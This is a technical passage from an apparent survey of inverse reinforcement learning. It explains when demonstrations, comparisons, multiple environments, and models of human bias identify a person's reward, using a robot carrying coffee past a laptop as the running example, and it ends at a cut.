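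Shaping is harmless as long as the reward depends on where the cup ends up. But many methods learn a reward that depends only on the state and action, so the term γΦ(s′) becomes an average over the outcomes of that action in the training environment. Suppose γ = 0.9 and pushing left from the start moves the cup to a spot with potential 5, while all other potentials are zero. Shaping adds 4.5 to the reward for pushing left and subtracts 5 when the cup leaves the spot one step later. Discounting reduces that 5 to 4.5, so the two cancel. If a box then blocks the cup, so that pushing left leaves it where it is, the robot still receives the extra 4.5 for every push but never reaches the spot where the 5 would be subtracted. Unless the other rewards are large, its best plan is to push against the box forever.

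Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much freedom of this kind remains. They assume an *entropy-regularised* teacher, who maximises reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour. Such a teacher follows a version of the noisily rational rule. Let π(a|s) be the teacher's probability of taking action a in state s, T(s′|s, a) the probability that this leads to s′, and λ the weight of the bonus. Then for any function v of the state, the reward

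f(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

produces exactly the observed behaviour, and no reward outside this family does. The function v turns out to be the value of each state. On the grid of 125,000 cells described earlier, with six possible moves from each, a reward consists of 750,000 numbers. Behaviour supplies five independent probabilities per cell, or 625,000 numbers, which leaves 125,000 free. A teacher who moves the cup toward some spot may like the spot itself or may like what comes after it, and behaviour in one environment does not separate the two.

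A known deadline can separate rewards that fit the same demonstrations. On the last step, the teacher's choice depends only on immediate reward, and the way choices change as the deadline approaches shows how much the future mattered. Kim and colleagues proved that a long enough deadline identifies the reward up to an added constant if actions have predictable results, every state can be reached from every other, the reward stays the same over time, and the possible moves do not force the agent through groups of states in a fixed cycle. On a chessboard where every move goes between a black square and a white one, a designer could add a bonus on black squares and a matching penalty on white ones without affecting behaviour. Allowing one action that leaves the piece where it is removes this problem. Kim and colleagues therefore advise a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values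 to build a maze in which the mouse can stay still.

Randomness in the environment can make different rewards produce the same demonstrations. In one example, every action leads to a random state. One state is worth 10 more than the rest, but no action makes reaching it more likely, so the teacher acts at random. The demonstrations look the same as they would under a constant reward.

### What each kind of data can determine

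*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) extended this analysis to other kinds of teaching, including comparisons, in which a person says which of two trajectories is better. The table gives the paper's results for unlimited data from one environment.

| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by a perfect teacher | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in the states visited |
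| Demonstrations by a noisily rational teacher | Potential shaping; how reward divides among the possible outcomes of an action; rewards in places the teacher cannot reach |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with equal potential at all starting states; rewards in unreachable places |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectories of any length | Only the rewards of impossible moves |
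| Error-free comparisons of trajectories of any length | At least the overall scale, and the rewards of impossible moves |

A person who makes mistakes can be more informative than one who never does. Error-free comparisons show only how trajectories rank, not how much better one is than another. Under the noisily rational model, people make more mistakes when the difference is smaller, so frequent mistakes indicate that two trajectories are nearly equally good. This inference depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and a learner with the wrong model of people's mistakes will infer the wrong goals.

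Most of this ambiguity is harmless for a robot that stays in the environment where it learned. Every source in the table is enough to compute an optimal policy there, except error-free comparisons when outcomes are partly random. The ambiguity can matter when the environment changes. Suppose a fast movement spills the coffee half the time. A reward of −10 for a spill and +2 for no spill averages −4, and so does a reward of +2 for a spill and −10 for no spill, so the teacher behaves identically under both. On a steadier arm that spills one time in ten, the averages become +0.8 and −8.8, and a robot with the second reward will avoid the fast movement because it spills less often. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones, for any average value there is a reward that fits the old data and produces that value.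 The result holds only if the reward can depend on an action's outcome, so it is too pessimistic for a reward restricted to a few features of the current state.

### Choosing one reward by assumption

Most algorithms still return a single reward, so something other than the data must select it. In Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, all the weights on the line in the two-path example make the demonstrations equally probable, so only the prior distinguishes between them, however many trips the teacher makes. Penalties on large weights also select a reward. Penalising the sum of the squared weights selects w₁ = −0.69 and w₂ = 2.08. Penalising the sum of their absolute values, which favours *sparse* rewards with few nonzero weights, selects w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 2.31. With either choice, the robot carries the cup along the short path after someone moves the laptop. If the laptop is removed altogether,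 the first choice makes the robot prefer the longer path, while the second makes it indifferent.

The sparse choice also depends on the units. If we record the lengths as 10 and 12 instead of 1.0 and 1.2, the same penalty selects w₁ = −0.69 and w₂ = 0, the rival reward that ignores the laptop, even though the teacher hasn't changed. Requiring w₁ to be nonnegative would be much safer here, because it rules out the rival in any units. But this rule relies on knowing that people rarely want a longer carry for its own sake, and it would be wrong for wiping a table, where a longer path cleans more of the surface.

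Economists often fix the reward of one reference action. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) uses a general form of this convention, which specifies the average reward in each state under a chosen reference policy. This supplies the one number per state that Cao and colleagues found missing. The choice of numbers makes no difference in the original environment, but it matters in a new one. For example, if we assign zero reward to holding still in every position, we assume that the teacher doesn't mind the cup hovering over the keyboard.

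An assumption about the reward can help a great deal when it is true. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study rewards that change over time and look for the one that needs the fewest features. They learned a reward in an open grid of 25 cells and then added barriers. The resulting policy scored −1.2516 on a log-likelihood measure of how well it predicted correct behaviour, against −1.2495 for the true reward and −1.3236 for maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. But the true reward in this test consisted of two features with changing weights, whereas the maximum entropy method had to assume a constant reward. The learner also started from the teacher's exact policy. A companion experiment looked for the reward with the fewest changes over time, and the algorithm found all five changes reliably only with 8 million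 trajectories. With 200,000, which is still far more than people would demonstrate, it found 1.1 of them on average.

### Demonstrations in several scenes

A second scene can supply the missing equation. Let the teacher demonstrate after the laptop has moved, and suppose they take the short path six times in seven. Its reward must then exceed that of the long path by ln 6 = 1.79, so

0.2w₁ + 0.6w₂ = 1.79.

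Together with the first equation, this gives w₁ = 1.01 and w₂ = 2.65. The person who likes long trips is ruled out, with no assumption about which weights are plausible. (A spoken remark about the laptop, or a question from the robot, might have done the same.)

Cao and colleagues proved in general that demonstrations from two environments with the same reward identify it up to an added constant, if the environments differ enough. Demonstrations from a single environment can also be enough if the teachers discount the future at different rates. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test that a computer can run to check whether two environments differ enough. The test stacks the transition probabilities of both environments into one matrix and counts its independent columns. With n states,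 the reward is identifiable exactly when the count is 2n − 1. In a grid of 100 cells, reducing the share of moves on which the agent slipped from 40% to 20% made the second environment different enough.

Some rewards can't be identified no matter how many environments the teacher demonstrates in. This happens when part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of the agent's actions. If a person wanders around the room regardless of what the arm is doing, a bonus for the person standing by the window doesn't change the best way to carry the cup, so no demonstration can confirm or rule out the bonus. The ambiguity is harmless for the same reason. Rolland and colleagues tested this in a grid of 400 states with changing wind. After four teachers in four wind patterns, adding more teachers didn't narrow the possible rewards any further, and the true reward was still not identified.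 The reward they recovered still produced the optimal policy under a wind pattern that no teacher had faced. Their condition for this kind of transfer is that demonstrations in the new environment would add no information to the old ones.

Knowing which features make up the reward also helps. In an investment model, also with 400 states, two environments gave 552 independent columns, but identifying the reward required 799. Once the researchers specified that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities, the weights became exactly identifiable. This is a strong argument for hand-made features, provided they include everything the teacher cares about.

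All these conditions assume that the learner knows the teacher's probabilities exactly. With a finite number of demonstrations, two scenes can pass the test and still be too similar to help. Suppose that in the second scene the two paths differ in length by 0.2, as before, and in closeness by 0.55 instead of 0.6. If the correct weights are 1 and 2.64, the teacher takes the longer, safer path 78% of the time. In 100 trips, the robot could easily observe 80% by chance. The second equation would then be −0.2w₁ + 0.55w₂ = 1.386, and the only solution to the two equations would be w₁ = −6.93 and w₂ = 0. The robot would wrongly infer that the teacher prefers longer paths and doesn't care about closeness.

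Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) give another example in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The teacher prefers one of two states, but in both training environments actions have little or no effect on which state comes next. The correct reward with its sign reversed fits the demonstrations from one environment perfectly and those from the other almost perfectly, even though the environments pass the matrix test. In a third environment, where actions do affect the next state, a robot using the reversed reward heads for the state the teacher dislikes. They replace the yes-or-no test with angles that measure how much the reward ambiguities of two environments overlap. Demonstrations from two sufficiently different environments guarantee approximate transfer to any other, while demonstrations from a single environment support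 transfer only to slightly changed versions of it.

More demonstrations don't make up for a poorly chosen environment. In an example from *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), two grids share the same features but have different layouts. Teaching in one layout recovers a reward that works in both, while teaching in the other leaves the reward ambiguous, which can cause failure in the first.

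### Letting the learner choose the scene

Choosing scenes deliberately makes sense because moving a laptop usually takes less effort than giving another careful demonstration. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents the first method for choosing scenes that has a guarantee on how many demonstrations it needs. The learner first goes through a fixed list of environments in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly requests a demonstration in the environment expected to give the most information about what is still uncertain.

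The original two-path demonstrations don't determine where the weights lie on the line, along which w₁ rises by 3 for every 1 that w₂ rises. A trip is more informative about that position if the teacher's behaviour would respond more strongly to a change in the weights. By this measure, a trip in the scene with the moved laptop is about 400 times as informative as a trip in the near-copy with closeness 0.55.

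After the initial rounds, the worst loss across the listed environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on how many independent aspects of the reward the environments can reveal, not on the number of environments listed. An environment outside the list may have a further error that more data cannot remove, because it involves aspects of the reward that none of the listed environments reveal. The guarantee assumes an entropy-regularised teacher whose randomness the learner knows, a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, and a finite number of states. If the teacher departs from this model, an error proportional to the departure remains.

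The researchers tested the method on simulated teachers that met these assumptions exactly. One test used ten randomly generated environments with 20 states each, some similar and some very different. After 100 demonstrations, they measured the worst loss over 1,000 new environments.

| Method | Worst loss in new environments |
|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 0.126 |
| Active choice after initial rounds | 0.136 |
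| Each environment in turn | 0.196 |
| Behaviour cloning, one environment | 0.200 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, one environment | 0.244 |

The bottom two rows count against the argument that rewards transfer better than copied policies, since the reward learned in one environment transferred worse than plain copying. Learned rewards transferred better only when the demonstrations came from several environments. Actively choosing among the ten environments barely beat taking them in turn (0.029 against 0.032) when all ten were equally different from one another, and made no difference when all ten gave the same information about the reward.

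In a second test with 100 small mazes, actively choosing mazes from the start reached the same loss after 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did after 100. The active method often picked mazes with no route to any goal. A teacher who cannot reach a goal wanders evenly over the open cells, which shows that none of those cells is worth more than another.

In both tests the learner did best when it skipped the initial rounds, although the guarantee requires them. Villin and colleagues think this suggests their theory is too cautious. The required number of rounds also depends on the unknown reward, so they used a third of the budget for them. Applying the method to a robot arm would take more than a better rule for choosing that number, because the method recomputes an optimal policy for each environment as it learns and has so far run only on problems small enough to solve exactly.

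## What the method assumes about the person

Demonstrations in well-chosen scenes narrow down the reward only if the robot knows how the teacher's preferences produce their movements. In the two-path scene, the teacher took path B, around the laptop, on eight trips out of ten. With w₁ fixed at 1, the noisily rational model gives a laptop weight of 2.64. Suppose the laptop looks further from path A than it is from the teacher's chair, so they judge A's closeness as 0.7 instead of 1.0. The paths then differ in closeness by only 0.3 for this teacher, and taking B 80% of the time implies a weight of (1.386 + 0.2)/0.3 = 5.29. Identical recordings can therefore come from a teacher who cares twice as much about the laptop.

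In a 2017 essay on misspecification, Steinhardt and Evans write that an observer can be wrong about which actions were open to a person, what the person knew, and what they were planning for the long term. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an algorithm that assumes full knowledge will infer that they wanted a walk. If someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100, a model in which they enjoy the task predicts 99% of their actions correctly, and one with the right goal but small flaws elsewhere may well predict fewer. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that the robot has found the right reward.

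### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether any amount of observation could settle such questions. Their *planner* is the rule that turns a person's reward into a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A planner p and a reward R explain a policy π if p(R) = π. To give the observer every advantage, they assume it already knows what the person would do in every state and how the environment works.

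Even so, many pairs fit. All of these predict that the teacher takes path B 80% of the time:

| Planner | w₁, w₂ | What the teacher wants |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the better path (β = 1) | 1, 2.64 | Short trips, away from the laptop |
| Usually picks the worse path (β = −1) | −1, −2.64 | Long trips, close to the laptop |
| Picks B 80% of the time whatever the reward | Any | Anything at all |

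The last row fully proves their first theorem. For any policy and any reward, there is a planner that ignores the reward and outputs the policy, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward. They combine this with an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted rewards to show that, whatever policy the robot adopts, some reward that fits the evidence makes that policy's shortfall at least half of the largest possible.

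A second scene does not help here, although it resolved the ambiguity between the weights w₁ and w₂. A teacher who usually picks the worse path would still do so after someone moved the laptop, and the reversed pair would again predict every trip as well as the sensible pair does.

### Why the simplest pair is not the right one

When several explanations fit the data, a common remedy is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs both, and argue that choosing the simplest pair does not work.

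First, if a planner and a reward together explain the policy, running the planner on the reward computes the policy. No such pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.

Second, some absurd pairs are barely longer than that program. One combines a planner that ignores its input with a reward of zero. Another gives a point for whatever the person does in each state and nothing for any other action, so the person never makes a mistake. A third reverses both the planner and the reward of the second, so the person gets everything wrong.

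Third, changing the sign of both the planner and the reward in any sensible pair leaves the behaviour the same, because the two changes cancel. The new pair takes only a few more characters to write down.

Fourth, the sensible pair is probably much longer than the absurd ones, because it has to describe human biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers sway how much people will pay for goods, and a full description would have to explain why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

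The first three steps hold in any programming language that can express operations such as negation briefly. The fourth is a conjecture, which they support with evidence that people disagree about what counts as rational. But the practical problem does not depend on the conjecture. Even if the sensible pair were very short, its mirror image would be about as short, and a robot that adopted the mirror image would carry the coffee as close to the laptop as it could.

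They answer that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people want or how rational they are that do not come from observation. People routinely agree about what others want, so they must share some assumptions of this kind. For the cup, few people would dispute the assumption that the teacher takes better paths more often than worse ones. This assumption is enough to rule out the last two rows of the table, but it does not show that the teacher misjudges distances, so the laptop weight could still be 2.64 or 5.29.

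Their poker example is a harder case. Alice holds a full house, Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the better hand. These rewards are exact opposites, and both explain the call. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could tell from her code whether she had estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. With a human Alice, the observer would have to find the corresponding quantities in her brain and know what they represented.

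The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had described the same difficulty in 2015, in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. In the "easy" version, the observer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considered even this problem wide open. A perfectly accurate model of the teacher reproduces the teacher's mistakes, including spills. To do better, the robot has to know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, and predicting the behaviour more accurately does not identify them. Christiano accepts that a simple model of mistakes can be good enough in a narrow domain such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that it would be for designing a city. Carrying a cup is much more like driving, which helps explain why robotics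 has got so far using the noisily rational model.

### Learning the biases from data

If the planner is unknown, a robot might learn it from data along with the reward. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with simulated demonstrators in 14 × 14 mazes in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. The twelve demonstrators were an optimal one, five with a bias such as short-sightedness or overconfidence about where a move would lead, and a noisy version of each of these six. The researchers used a neural network as the planner and adjusted both the network and the rewards to fit 8,000 demonstrated policies.

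Two versions of the method each make a different assumption to get around the impossibility result. One was given the true reward in 7,000 of the mazes, learned the planner from those, and then inferred the reward in the other 1,000. The other was given no rewards but started from a network trained to imitate an optimal planner. The score is the share of the maximum reward that a robot would earn by planning for the inferred reward.

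| Treatment of the demonstrator | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assume they are optimal | 67% |
| Assume they are noisily rational | 80% |
| Learn the planner from mazes with known rewards | 90% |
| Learn the planner, starting from a near-optimal one | 86% |
| Learn the planner from an arbitrary start | 3% |

The last row shows the impossibility result in practice. This version predicted an optimal demonstrator's actions in new mazes with 72% accuracy, compared with 64% for the version that started near-optimal, but the rewards it learned were almost worthless. Its score was also the same for all twelve demonstrators, as one would expect if the network had learned to ignore the reward.

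Shah and colleagues were nevertheless disappointed with the idea, because a neural network is an imprecise planner, and they concluded that the resulting loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the biases. With an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner scored 98%, while the learned ones reached only 86% to 87%. Their full results are more favorable to learning. Averaged over all twelve demonstrators, the exact planner scored only 72%, because it fell to 9% with a noisily rational one. Data is a more serious obstacle for a robot arm, since no teacher will supply thousands of demonstrations for which the robot already knows the reward. The method also assumes that the person has the same biases in every task.

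### When a known bias helps

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found with simulated demonstrators that a person's bias can help a robot learn their reward function if the robot knows about the bias. In one test, a person crosses a slippery 5 × 5 grid that contains a hole, a large reward and a small one. A rational person always detours round the hole to the large reward, whether the small one is worth 1 or nothing, so the robot learns nothing about the small reward. A short-sighted person, who plans only five steps ahead, goes to the small reward if it is worth anything and to the large one otherwise. A robot that knows about the short-sightedness can tell from this choice whether the small reward has any value.

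But the same trip misleads a robot that models the person as noisily rational. A person who plans at most four steps ahead may have walked to the nearby reward without considering the distant one. The robot assumes that they compared the two, and concludes that the nearby reward cannot be worth much less than the distant one.

Chan and colleagues repeated the comparison in a driving simulation with four possible rewards. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so watching them taught the robot almost nothing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged. Watching them gave the robot about as much information as narrowing the four candidates to two. On small random tasks, seven of eight types of irrationality improved inference at some strength, though many made it worse at extreme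 strengths.

All these gains require the right model of the person. When the robot treated a systematically biased person as noisily rational, it could draw worse conclusions than if it had ignored the demonstrations and kept its prior beliefs. But an approximate model was often good enough. In many cases, a robot given the type of bias but not its strength still did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality.

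Steinhardt and Evans give an example of procrastination in which Alice has nine days to write a paper and leaves it until the last day. After six days of watching her relax, an algorithm that allows only for random mistakes assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she writes it, the algorithm attributes her behavior to noise, and its estimate returns to roughly where it started. An algorithm that also allows for her overvaluing the present never assigns a high probability to her not caring. This supports Rohin Shah's suggestion, in a note introducing Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, that a hand-written model of human biases will be incomplete but still better than assuming that people act optimally.

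These experiments used simulated people because researchers can't measure how far an inferred reward is from a real person's without already knowing what that person wants.

### How wrong the model can be

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify exactly which errors in the model of the person are harmless, given unlimited data. They count an inferred reward as good enough if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward or, by a weaker standard, if it makes the same policies optimal. Under either standard, an error is harmless exactly when the real person, pursuing the true reward, behaves as the model would for some equivalent reward.

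A wrong rationality parameter passes this test because it only rescales the reward, but a wrong discount factor can fail it. Suppose a person can have a prize worth 1 now or a prize worth 2 in ten steps, and discounts the future by 0.9 per step while the robot assumes 0.99. The person treats the later prize as worth 2 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.70 today. The robot infers from that figure that the prize itself is worth 0.70/0.99¹⁰ = 0.77. It therefore ranks the larger prize below the smaller one and will always choose the smaller one, even though the person would have been better off waiting.

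Real models of people will be slightly wrong in ways that nobody has identified, so it also matters whether small errors in the model can cause large errors in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that they can. They measure the gap between the model and the person by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If actions are continuous, then for any set of demonstrations there is a possible person whose gap from the model is arbitrarily small, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward exceeds half its largest possible value.

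Hong and colleagues' proof relies on a person whose behaviour differs from the standard model only around the exact actions in the recordings. In their example, a person with one particular kind of reward is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose an action within a tiny interval around the recorded one. The interval is so narrow that the person's overall behaviour hardly differs from the model's predictions. But the recorded action is now overwhelming evidence for that kind of reward, and a robot using the standard model misses it. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, because the deviation has to coincide with the recorded actions.

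They also prove a reassuring result. Suppose that, for both the person and the model, the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of the reward's parameters, with curvature at least c. Roughly, once a change in the reward has made an action less attractive, more of the same change cannot make it attractive again. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence.

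The two-path scene meets this condition if w₂ has to lie between 0 and 4. Suppose the correct weight is 2.64, but a slight bias makes the teacher take path B 75% of the time instead of 80%. The KL divergence is 0.0074 and c is 0.032, so the squared error can be at most 0.46. The robot infers a weight of 2.16, so the squared error is 0.23.

The condition fails in some simple navigation problems, and the bound can be too loose to be useful. Hong and colleagues show that the divergence added by short-sightedness is at most proportional to the error in the discount factor. But with four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 for the person and 0.99 for the model, their formula allows a divergence of up to 720.

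Their experiments are more encouraging. In grids and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, smaller errors in the model of the person were associated with smaller errors in the inferred reward. This held for several simulated biases and for a policy cloned from ten human players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. To imitate scientific progress, the researchers blended a near-optimal model with increasing proportions of the cloned policy, and the inferred location of the landing pad became steadily more accurate. This is an easy test because each blend is closer to the correct model than the last, while a psychologist's revisions to a model of people may not move steadily toward the truth.

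### Options the teacher never had

The noisily rational model compares what the teacher did with everything else they could have done, so the robot also needs to know what the alternatives were. Suppose the robot's model includes a third route for the cup, path C, round the far side of the table, with length 1.1 and closeness 0.1. The teacher cannot reach that far and continues to take B eight times and A twice. Because the model treats C as available, the teacher appears to be choosing never to use the path that best avoids the laptop. With w₁ fixed at 1, the fitted laptop weight falls from 2.64 to about 0.004, and the robot will carry the coffee along path A, straight past the laptop.

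In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) describe a shopper who notices only the expensive peanuts in flashy packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger pack will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. They divide such errors into five classes, by how the robot's list of options overlaps with the person's and whether the best option is on both lists. In simulated grids containing lava, the median loss was zero in every class, because the errors usually did not change the robot's plan.

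The average loss was far higher in one class than in the others. In this class, each list contains options that the other lacks, and the best option is only on the robot's list. The average loss was 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the robot's list contained all of the person's options and the best option was still missing from the person's. The loss is severe when the person has only bad options and picks the least bad, but everything else on the robot's list is better. Because the person appears to have chosen the worst option, the robot infers the opposite of what they want. In one example, it concluded that a person who was trying to avoid lava wanted to take long paths through it.

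Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, because that makes this worst case less likely. But in the cup example the robot went wrong by adding an option, so this advice can also lead to errors. For a robot arm, it would be safer to model the teacher's reach or ask whether path C was possible.

### Preferences outside the feature list

The robot may also lack a feature that matters to the teacher. Suppose its list contains only length and closeness to the laptop, and a visitor sits down at the table. To keep the cup away from the visitor, the teacher takes path D, which has length 1.6 and passes the laptop as closely as path A. D is worse than B on both of the robot's features and no better than A on either.

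If a robot assumes that β = 1 and w₁ = 1, and that w₂ is equally likely to be 0, 2 or 4 at the start, then after three trips by path D, with A and B as the alternatives, it assigns an 85% probability to w₂ being 0. It infers that the laptop probably doesn't matter, although the teacher chose path D to protect a visitor.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, propose that the robot infer β along with the weights. If some weights explain the person's behaviour well, the estimate of β is high and the robot learns from the behaviour as usual. If no weights do, the estimate is close to zero and the robot hardly changes its beliefs about the weights. In the example, suppose β is equally likely to be 0 or 1 at the start. Path D has a probability of one third if β is 0, because the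 teacher then chooses at random, and at most 0.23 if β is 1. After three trips, the robot is 88% sure that β is 0, and its belief that w₂ is 0 has risen only from 33% to 39%.

This test detects behaviour that the robot's features cannot explain, but it does not identify the cause, because a clumsy teacher and a missing feature both lead to a low β. It also fails when a listed feature happens to fit behaviour that has another cause. If the visitor sits next to path A, a teacher who wants only to avoid the visitor will take path B. A positive laptop weight then fits the trips, so β stays high and the robot confidently but wrongly attributes the teacher's choice to the laptop.

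### Teachers who exaggerate

So far the teacher has just been doing the task, but someone who knows that a robot is watching may do it differently. Suppose that the teacher's weights are both 1. Path B then has a total cost of 1.6, and a wide arc with length 1.5 and closeness 0.2 has a total cost of 1.7. The teacher would normally take B but may choose the arc to show the robot that the laptop matters. A robot that assumes the teacher chose the arc because it had the lowest cost will infer that w₂ is at least 1.5.

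*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments in which people asked to show a task behaved differently from people asked only to do it, in ways that a mathematical model of teaching had predicted. Standard inverse reinforcement learning learned better from the people asked to show the task, even though it does not account for teaching.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) models the interaction as a game in which the person and the robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. Because the robot will act on what it learns, a demonstration that earns slightly less reward now can lead to more reward later by making the robot more helpful. The paper proves that acting as if they were alone is generally not optimal for the person. In the best joint strategies, the person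 teaches, and the robot interprets their actions as teaching.

That requires the robot to know that it is being taught. If it expects exaggeration and the person is just moving a cup, it will take an ordinary trip along path B to mean that the laptop hardly matters, since a teacher who cared would have taken the wide arc. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) proved that the literal assumption is safer when the robot doesn't know whether it is being taught.

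The proof follows from how Milli and Dragan define the players. The literal robot is the best possible partner for a person who just does the task, so a robot that expects teaching cannot get that person a better result. A person who teaches chooses their actions to suit the literal robot, so with that robot they do at least as well as a person who doesn't teach. The literal robot's worst result is therefore at least as good as the other robot's. The robot that expects teaching does better only if the person teaches as it expects, and Milli and Dragan's experiments with human data confirmed that this assumption is fragile.

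### Teachers who are still learning

A teacher who has never used a joystick will improve during the session, but the usual model counts the first trip as much as the last. Suppose the teacher picks paths A and B equally often on the first ten trips, then takes B 80% of the time. After 20 trips, B's share is 65% and the fitted laptop weight is 1.37. After 100 trips, the share is 77% and the weight is 2.35. The estimate approaches 2.64, the weight for an 80% share, but slowly, because the average still includes the early trips.

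Abdel Sadek and colleagues use averages of this kind to recover the preferences of a noisily rational learner, and work out how fast the estimate improves. If the total error in the learner's own estimates after T steps grows no faster than √T, the observer's average error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T. The observer doesn't need to know when the learner stopped making beginner's mistakes. The guarantee is weak for actions the learner rarely takes, because taking such an action a few more or fewer times changes the estimate a lot.

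When an observer knows only that a learner makes fewer costly mistakes over time, it may learn nothing beyond which action is best. A person who takes the same path on every trip fits that description whether that path is the only good one or all the paths are equally good. The observer can match the person's performance by copying their most recent choice, but has no basis for choosing another path when the usual one is blocked.

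## Learning rewards from images and video

Most of the methods described so far start from quantities that someone has already measured, such as the length of a path or the cup's distance from the laptop. A camera supplies only pixel values, 268,203 of them for a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, and no single value gives the distance to the laptop. The robot therefore has to learn the features along with the reward, often from a handful of videos. In 2016 Finn and colleagues tried to learn rewards directly from pixels and failed. Methods that worked began with a network already trained to recognise things in other images.

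### Perceptual rewards from a dozen videos

One early approach was to photograph the finished task and reward the robot for making its camera image resemble the photograph. Sermanet, Xu and Levine (2016), in *Unsupervised Perceptual Rewards for Imitation Learning*, point out that the photograph doesn't show which parts of it matter, so a robot may respond to the light and shadow on a door instead of to whether the door is open.

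One method used about 1.45 million internal activations per frame from Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, as features. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning would then require computing Z, a normalising sum over all possible trajectories. To avoid this, the method assumed that every sequence of images is physically possible and that each feature at each moment is independent of all the others, which splits Z into one small term per feature. If the reward is quadratic, each feature s follows a normal distribution, and learning only requires computing its mean μ and standard deviation σ in the demonstrations. Up to a constant, the reward is the sum of −(s − μ)²/(2σ²) over the features. Features that hardly varied in the demonstrations therefore get large weights, even if they were steady only by chance, for example because a lamp stayed on.

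For tasks with several steps, an algorithm cuts each video into segments whose frames look alike. A classifier learns to recognise each segment, and each step counts twice as much toward the reward as the one before. A Gaussian model overfitted badly when it used thousands of features, so the researchers either selected 32 of them or used a linear classifier instead.

A robot arm used the reward to learn to open a door. It started from a hand-guided motion that worked about 10% of the time, and after 110 practice attempts it opened the door consistently. It learned about as fast as it did with a reward based on a sensor in the door handle, even when the video-based reward was learned only from videos of people. Pouring was harder to measure. In one video, the reward stayed flat while liquid ran into a glass, probably because the clear liquid looked like the glass.

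### Success classifiers and DVD

A success classifier is a network that judges whether an image or video shows a completed task. Its training labels can come from people who mark videos or, in some systems, from what a demonstrator says aloud. It gives no useful signal to a robot that never succeeds by chance, and its errors can harm training. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) tested a classifier built on a vision-language model (VLM), a large network trained on images and text together, on attempts by a simulated two-armed robot. Only 33% of the attempts it labeled successful were real successes, and using it to filter training data often made the cloned policy worse.

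Chen, Nair and Finn (2021), in *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*, trained a classifier to judge whether two videos show the same task. Their method, DVD, learns from a small set of robot videos and thousands of clips of people doing everyday things, sorted by activity. A person then supplies one video of the desired task. A second network predicts what the camera would show for many possible action sequences. DVD compares each predicted video with the one supplied, and the robot carries out the action sequence whose video matches best.

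When DVD learned from robot videos alone, it closed a drawer in 67% of simulated trials but turned a faucet in only 1%, which suggests that it sent the arm to the same area whatever the person's video showed. Adding human videos of nine activities raised the faucet result to 53%, while the drawer result fell to 58%. On a real arm in a new scene, DVD closed a toy kitchen door in 13 of 20 trials when its training included human videos of six activities, 10 with twelve activities, and 5 without human videos.

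DVD's training labels are activity names such as "closing something". They don't describe how to close it, so DVD cannot learn from them that someone wants a door pushed gently.

### Labelling a demonstration by the clock

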